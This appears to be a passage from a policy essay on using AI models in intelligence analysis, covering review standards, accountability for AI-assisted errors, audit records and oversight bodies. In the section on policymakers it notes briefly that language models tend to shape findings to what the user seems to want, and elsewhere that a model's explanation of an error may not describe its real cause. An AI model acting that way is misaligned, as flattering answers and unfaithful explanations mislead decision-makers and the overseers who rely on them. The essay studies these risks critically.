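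"The new airfield is likely to host bombers within a year. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which is based on an intercepted call and recent imagery. A contractor plans to extend the runway. The airfield could instead be for cargo."

A filter on the agency's classified network selected 400 of 40,000 documents. A model translated a call, and another model wrote the paragraph. An analyst changed two words, and her supervisor read the text for ten minutes.

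The paragraph looks fairly compliant. It keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, names its main sources and gives an alternative. Endnotes would direct readers to the call and the photographs. A strict evaluator would object that the draft mentions the cargo explanation without assessing it, but several more serious questions have no clear answer in the rules.

| Question | Nearest rule | What remains open |
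|---|---|---|
| Must the endnote say that software translated the call? | Directive 206 asks for the most original usable source | There is no required place for the translator, human or machine |
| Is "a contractor plans to extend the runway" evidence? | Directive 203 separates evidence from assumptions and judgements | Which category includes unchecked machine output |
| Must the White House know about the AI? | Directive 505 requires a notice of substantial influence | What "substantially" means, and whether an assessment is "data" |
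| Must a linguist check the call? | Directive 505 lets staff challenge AI findings | When, if ever, they have to |
| Should the draft mention the 39,600 unread documents? | Directive 203 asks analysts to identify critical gaps | Whether material that a filter rejected is a gap |
| Whose confidence is "moderate"? | Directive 203 refers to the analyst's confidence | Whether keeping the model's phrase is enough to make it hers |

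The last question matters because, under Directive 203, accuracy includes whether the customer receives the message the analyst intended to send. If the model supplied the word "moderate" and the analyst left it alone because it looked reasonable, she may not have intended any particular message. Her supervisor could find out by asking what would have made her write "low". If she mentions the unchecked translation, "low" was probably the right word.

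Stricter rules could make papers worse if they forced analysts to answer all six questions every time. A daily report on road closures does not need a paragraph about its translation software. But the airfield judgement depends on the call, so a linguist should listen to it before release. If no linguist is available, the draft should say that it assumes the translation is correct.

### One standard or many

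Officials told CNN that the United States has no single standard for checking information produced by AI, according to Hindustan Times. Directives 203 and 505 do apply to all the intelligence agencies, but they mostly set aims, such as accuracy and accountability, and leave each agency to decide how to check a translation or a draft. It is uncertain whether they bound the special operations analyst in the ship case. Employing analysts does not automatically make a military command part of the intelligence community, although the Pentagon may impose similar standards through its own rules.

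Letting each agency set its own rules has advantages. An imagery agency can check whether software has found a ship by looking at the photograph, while an officer who runs a foreign agent may have to wait months for the next meeting to check what the agent meant. A single detailed procedure would suit at least one of them badly, and one written for today's models might be obsolete within a year or two. Directive 203 already lets agencies add standards that suit their own work. Agencies that use different methods may also miss different errors, which gives a second agency a better chance of catching the first one's mistake.

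When a report leaves the agency that wrote it, an analyst elsewhere needs to know whether "reviewed" means that a linguist listened to the call or that a supervisor read the English. If agencies use the word differently, she will either repeat the check or assume that it was thorough. She is more likely to assume so when she is in a hurry, and The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the rapid adoption of AI was pressing analysts to produce and share information faster.

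The Cipher Brief contributor who wants a record of data, prompts and model choice would build that requirement into the tools, and says the recent directive on AI makes a start. Another contributor argues that the current standards on sourcing and confidence were designed for human work and that agency leaders should redesign them deliberately. Both proposals are reasonable, but full records of every prompt could make it harder for another agency to find the few facts it urgently needs.

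A common rule could apply whenever an agency passes on a report. The report's author would state which important claims depend on machine output, whether anyone compared them with the original material, and what that person was qualified to check. Each agency could still choose its own method of checking. ODNI could then give every agency the same old reports with planted errors and compare how many errors each method caught and how long it took. If the imagery agency's method for checking classifier labels worked twice as well as the others, the other agencies would have a reason to copy it.

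## Who answers when an AI-assisted judgement is wrong

Suppose the airfield assessment persuades the defence minister to spend £2 billion on air defences. A year later the airfield is full of freight. A linguist replays the intercepted call and finds that the contractor said "resurface", which the software had translated as "extend". Responsibility for this error covers three separate duties. Someone has to explain how the claim got into the assessment, someone has to correct it and warn everyone else who relied on it, and someone has to bear the consequences, such as losing a job, a contract or an election.

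Reviewers have to explain why a judgement was wrong before they assign blame, because a judgement can turn out wrong without anyone having done bad work. Even a well-calibrated analyst will sometimes be wrong, and punishing her for that would teach her to call everything "possible". A mistranslated recording is different, because someone could have caught the error by listening to it.

The table gives one reasonable way to divide the duties.

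| | Explain | Correct | Bear the consequences | Where AI leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | What evidence she relied on | Report her doubts as soon as she has them | Her appraisal or her job | She can't say why the model chose "extend" |
| Reviewer | What she checked and what she skipped | Hold or recall the paper | A share of the blame for what she approved | She may have seen only the English text |
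| Agency head | Why the agency used this tool with these checks | Retract the paper, warn its readers and fix or withdraw the tool | Dismissal or a smaller budget | He may not know which other papers relied on the tool |
| Supplier | How it tested the model and what it has changed since | Repair the fault and tell other customers | Penalties or a lost contract | It may not be allowed to see the secret material that the model misread |
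| Decision-maker | What she asked for and how she read the answer | Reverse the decision if she can | Her office | She may not know that anyone used AI |

The model can't fill any of these gaps. It has no job or money to lose. It will generate an explanation if an investigator asks for one, but that explanation is new text and may not describe what produced the original error.

Suppliers are easy to overlook because they don't sign assessments. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that commercial platforms now help determine what appears on a commander's screen before a decision, by leaving out some data and ranking some threats as urgent. It calls this "epistemic delegation". A supplier could bury the freight contract by changing a ranking rule, without anyone at the agency deciding to do so.

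### Keeping responsibility with the agency

The simplest position is that whoever issues the assessment answers for all of it. Hughes and colleagues take this view of technical errors in the AI's output. Defense One reported Ellis's promise that the CIA's software won't think for its analysts. That promise suggests the same position, because analysts who still do the thinking should be able to defend the result.

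There are good reasons to hold the agency fully responsible. The minister knows whom to call. Only the agency can see both the evidence and how its staff used the tool. And if it could pass part of the blame to a supplier, it would have less reason to test the software before relying on it.

*The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, proposes using AI to shrink the part of a military headquarters staff that produces information, while leaving largely intact the part that coordinates it and has to "answer for it". In a trial it describes at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drew up plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The comparison favours the software, because its supplier had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks.

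Even if 97 per cent of plans worked, the remaining staff would have to find the three in every hundred that did not. They may get worse at this if they no longer make plans themselves, even though they still have a formal duty to answer for them. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, by a former official who did such staff work, warns that too much automation would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

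The people who chose the tool must also share responsibility. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. He is right, but if a director tells 1,000 analysts to use a tool that he expects to cause a few serious errors a year, those errors are a predictable result of his decision. An analyst who makes one of them may have been no more careless than her colleagues.

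### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest operator, who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for part of the cooling system, so the operators inferred the water level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people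 had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, describes a position closer to that of someone reviewing an AI draft. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the software work together, so when they fail together, only the pilot is left to blame.

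An agency could create the same problem by approving a translation tool on condition that "a human reviews all output". Every error that reached a minister would then count as a failure of review, even if the reviewer had ten minutes and didn't speak the language. The errors wouldn't count against the tool, and the agency would replace the reviewer with someone equally unable to catch them.

The comparison fits a crisis or a targeting cell better than a long-term assessment. The pilots had a little over four minutes between the blocked sensors and the crash, whereas an analyst may have days and can often refuse to use a sentence she hasn't checked. Elish also chose her accidents to illustrate a pattern in public blame, so they can't show how often it occurs. She does not examine legal liability, but she suggests that public perceptions may influence formal inquiries and that people who believe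 they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

She also gives a case in which the blame fell instead on the manufacturer and its software. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered none. The operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Investigators also had months to look into the accidents before they became public.

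The analyst in the Chinese ship case is much harder to judge fairly from the reports, because the public doesn't know who approved the chatbot, what training she had or how soon her superiors wanted an answer. She is an obvious candidate for a crumple zone, but she also seems to have had real control, since by CNN's account she sent the report out herself. Both could be true. Senior people can face blame too. The watchdog's investigation of West Midlands Police covers the former chief constable as well as a staff member.

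A manager deciding whether to discipline an analyst could ask whether the analyst had the evidence, knowledge, time and authority needed for a proper review. If she had them all and didn't use them, the error is largely hers. Otherwise, the manager should look at who set the deadline or bought the tool.

### Intelligence as delegation

Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers hand over both their "senses" (collecting information) and their "sense-making" (working out what it means). A minister who has delegated both doesn't need to know which employee did what. If the agency gives part of the work to a model, she can still hold the agency to account, much as a homeowner can hold a builder to account for a subcontractor's wiring.

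*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, as well as assigning tasks. An agency can give a model the task of translating a call and even the authority to discard calls that look irrelevant. A builder can make a subcontractor pay for faulty work, but an agency can't make a model bear the consequences of its errors, so accountability has to rest with a person or an organisation. This is harder to arrange when one AI agent passes work to another, because the analyst may not know that the second agent exists.

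Martin's distinction suggests a tempting rule of delegating the senses to AI and keeping the sense-making for people. Other articles in the CIA's journal give this rule some support. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that agencies might trust AI with routine updates and summaries of fragmentary reports, provided people stay involved. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

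But the airfield error arose in translation, which belongs with the senses, and it decided the outcome. A better rule would be to delegate a task only when a named person can check the result well enough to defend it. A linguist can do this for a translated call, but nobody can fully check a filter that discards 39,600 documents. The agency head should therefore answer for the decision to use the filter, not the analyst who received the other 400.

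The plan by Grunspan and colleagues to run collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time would make it harder to name the person who answers for a judgement. An ordinary assessment has a date and an approval, but a continuously updated one might call the bombers "likely" at 9.40, when the minister reads it, and "unlikely" at 10.15, after she has left for a meeting. The agency would have to save the version she read and record who was responsible for it at the time.

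### What an investigator needs

An investigator looking into the airfield error would want six kinds of record.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the model ever received the freight contract |
| Prompts | Whether the analyst asked only for evidence of bombers |
| Model version and settings | Whether a known fault affected the translation |
| Discarded outputs | Whether the model gave other answers first |
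| Edits | Who deleted "possibly" |
| Approvals | Who approved the paper, what she had seen and how long she took |

Discarded outputs are probably the easiest records to lose. Suppose the analyst asks the model the same question five times, gets "cargo" three times and "bombers" twice, and keeps only one "bombers" answer because it matches her own view. The file would then appear to support the assessment, without showing that the model's answers were divided.

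In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026), Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, a software supplier, points to a related gap. An analyst who pastes part of a report into a model knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't. Suitor wants each product to include the customer's original question, the background of the sources, the evidence for and against, the earlier judgements, and a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. His company has an interest in selling such systems, but the list is sensible. It should also include the model version.

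The practitioners in The Cipher Brief go further and would replace the finished product with a searchable, auditable log of the analysis. This would help an investigator, but a minister can't take a log into a meeting. The log may also omit some of what influenced the analyst. It would record that she rejected the cargo explanation, but perhaps not that her supervisor had called it silly in the corridor.

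Good records may not be enough to investigate an error if the model has changed. A saved transcript shows what the model wrote in March. To learn whether a neutral question would have produced a different answer, the investigator has to run the March model again, and the supplier may have replaced it in June. Even the same version can give different answers to the same prompt, so she would need to run it many times. An agency can keep a copy of an open model that it runs on its own computers, but if it rents a model over a network, it would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep a copy.

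Several suppliers may also contribute to one system, as Palantir and Anthropic did in Maven. If the system proposes a bad target, the fault could lie in the government's database, in the software that retrieved the entry or in the language model that interpreted it. Each organisation could truthfully say that its part had worked as designed. The number of suppliers may grow, since President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered agencies to buy AI faster. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the CIA has set up an office to deal with companies, and that the office has already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX.

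Secrecy further divides the evidence between the agency and the supplier. The agency has the intercept and the prompt but may not know how the supplier trained or altered the model, and the supplier may not be allowed to read the intercept. Somebody with clearance to examine the evidence on both sides has to put it together, and the contract should provide for this before anything goes wrong.

The one-year minimum for keeping chat transcripts may also be too short. The Senate committee reported on the Iraq estimate in 2004, almost two years after the estimate was published, and the note about the school in Minab was about seven years old when the missile hit. An agency that kept records for only the minimum period could delete them before anyone knew there was a mistake. Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would create a target for spies, so agencies could reasonably keep full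 records for key judgements and much less for routine summaries.

### Inspectors, legislatures and courts

An inspector general works inside a department and can usually read its classified files, so an inspector general's review is the most promising way to find out how a particular report was produced. The inspector may need a subpoena or a contract clause to get a supplier's internal test results, and also depends on the department having kept the records.

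Legislatures can hold hearings and withhold money, but they rely heavily on the government for information. RadarOnline's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation published on 3 November 2026. Two people told Reuters that members of Congress had temporarily stopped receiving reports from ODNI after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), which reproduces part of the Reuters story, describes the interruptions as brief and adds that the director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. A committee that can't rely on receiving finished reports will probably struggle to get logs of AI prompts.

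Courts have the least reach, because a judge needs a case and a bad assessment rarely gives anyone a legal claim against its author. A family that lost a child in a strike might sue, but the American government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. That evidence could include the intercept and the AI prompt that explain the mistake.

All these bodies also work slowly, and an investigation that comes months later can't stop a strike. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight if AI proposes targets at machine speed, because they designed it for decisions made at human speed. It calls for allied governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. Software could, for example, alert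 an inspector whenever someone approves a target within seconds.

An inquiry's terms of reference also affect who gets the blame. The presidential commission on Iraq had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence, so it could find fault only with the agencies. They deserved the criticism, but they may also have taken blame that others should have shared.

### The policymaker's part

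A minister who demands an answer by noon is also deciding how much checking it will get. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in American naval intelligence, writes that digital platforms that reward speed can make restraint harder to sustain. He regards the pressure as structural, not intentional, and says it rarely causes an immediate error. A minister may therefore see no harm in asking for the next paper even sooner. The agency can make the choice explicit by telling her, "You can have this at noon without a linguist's check, or tomorrow with one." If the translation is wrong, she shares the responsibility if she chose noon knowing the check would be missing, but not if nobody told her.

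The minister's wording also matters. If she asks "Why is our rival building a bomber base?", she has already assumed that it is a bomber base. A good analyst would first check whether it is. A language model might do so too, but models tend to adjust their findings to what the user seems to want. Her original wording should therefore stay in the file, so that an investigator can see whether the error began with her question.

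More leaders may soon put such questions to AI themselves. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* claims that the intelligence agencies' share of the information reaching decision-makers is "rapidly shrinking" as commercial services grow. This is plausible, though the article gives no figures. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leaves people to select the targets.

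There is a good case for letting leaders consult chatbots directly. A minister who explores a subject with one may come to her briefing with better questions, and she has always been free to read newspapers. But a newspaper has an editor, and her advisers can read the same article and tell her if it is wrong. Nobody else may ever see the chatbot's answer. If she acts on it, she takes on the duties of the analyst and the reviewer as well as her own, usually without their training or access to the sources. She could avoid most of the danger by keeping the transcript and having an analyst check the answer before she acts on it.

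### The CIA's retractions

Policymakers can also press for agreeable answers, or appear to. On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis reached the same conclusion. The CIA (2026) said the products fell short of tradecraft standards and had not been independent of political considerations.

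The agency released redacted versions of three of the 19, on women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). All three predate ChatGPT, and the announcement does not cite AI as a cause of the problems in any of the 19. The dispute is about who gets to enforce the standards.

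Critics see political pressure coming from the administration itself. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, an article on the politicisation of American intelligence, argues that intelligence staff are learning from firings and the loss of security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. That charge is much broader than the retractions and could be true even if all 19 products were poor. Even if Ratcliffe acted in good faith, some of the products could have been sound.

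Ratcliffe's side has a reasonable argument. An agency head should correct bad work, including his predecessors', and analysts can't be the only judges of their own objectivity. One of the three released reports dates from Trump's first term, so the review wasn't limited to his opponents' years in office. But the president is also the agency's most important reader, and a board that he appoints can't easily show that it chose independently of him. The announcement doesn't say which judgements were false or which standards each report broke. A more convincing review would have published its criteria, drawn a random sample and had outside reviewers from both parties score the papers without knowing which administration had issued them. It would also have been free to fault papers that the president liked.

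The question of who enforces the standards will also arise with the CIA's AI co-workers, which are supposed to compare drafts with those standards. Someone has to decide what the software flags. Flagging missing sources will help everyone, but if an agency head had it flag subjects he considered political, it could discourage thousands of papers before anyone wrote them, and there would be no retraction for outsiders to argue about. Nothing public suggests that the CIA plans this, but inspectors and Congress should be able to see the list of what the software checks.

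Audit records could also endanger analysts. An investigator could use a log to trace how a translation error spread, but a hostile manager could use the same log to find out who had asked the model for evidence against the president's view. Analysts who feared this would stop asking the model such questions, so more complete logging would make the records less reliable. An agency could reduce the risk by letting an inspector general control access to the logs, and by requiring managers to state which suspected error they were investigating before reading the logs.
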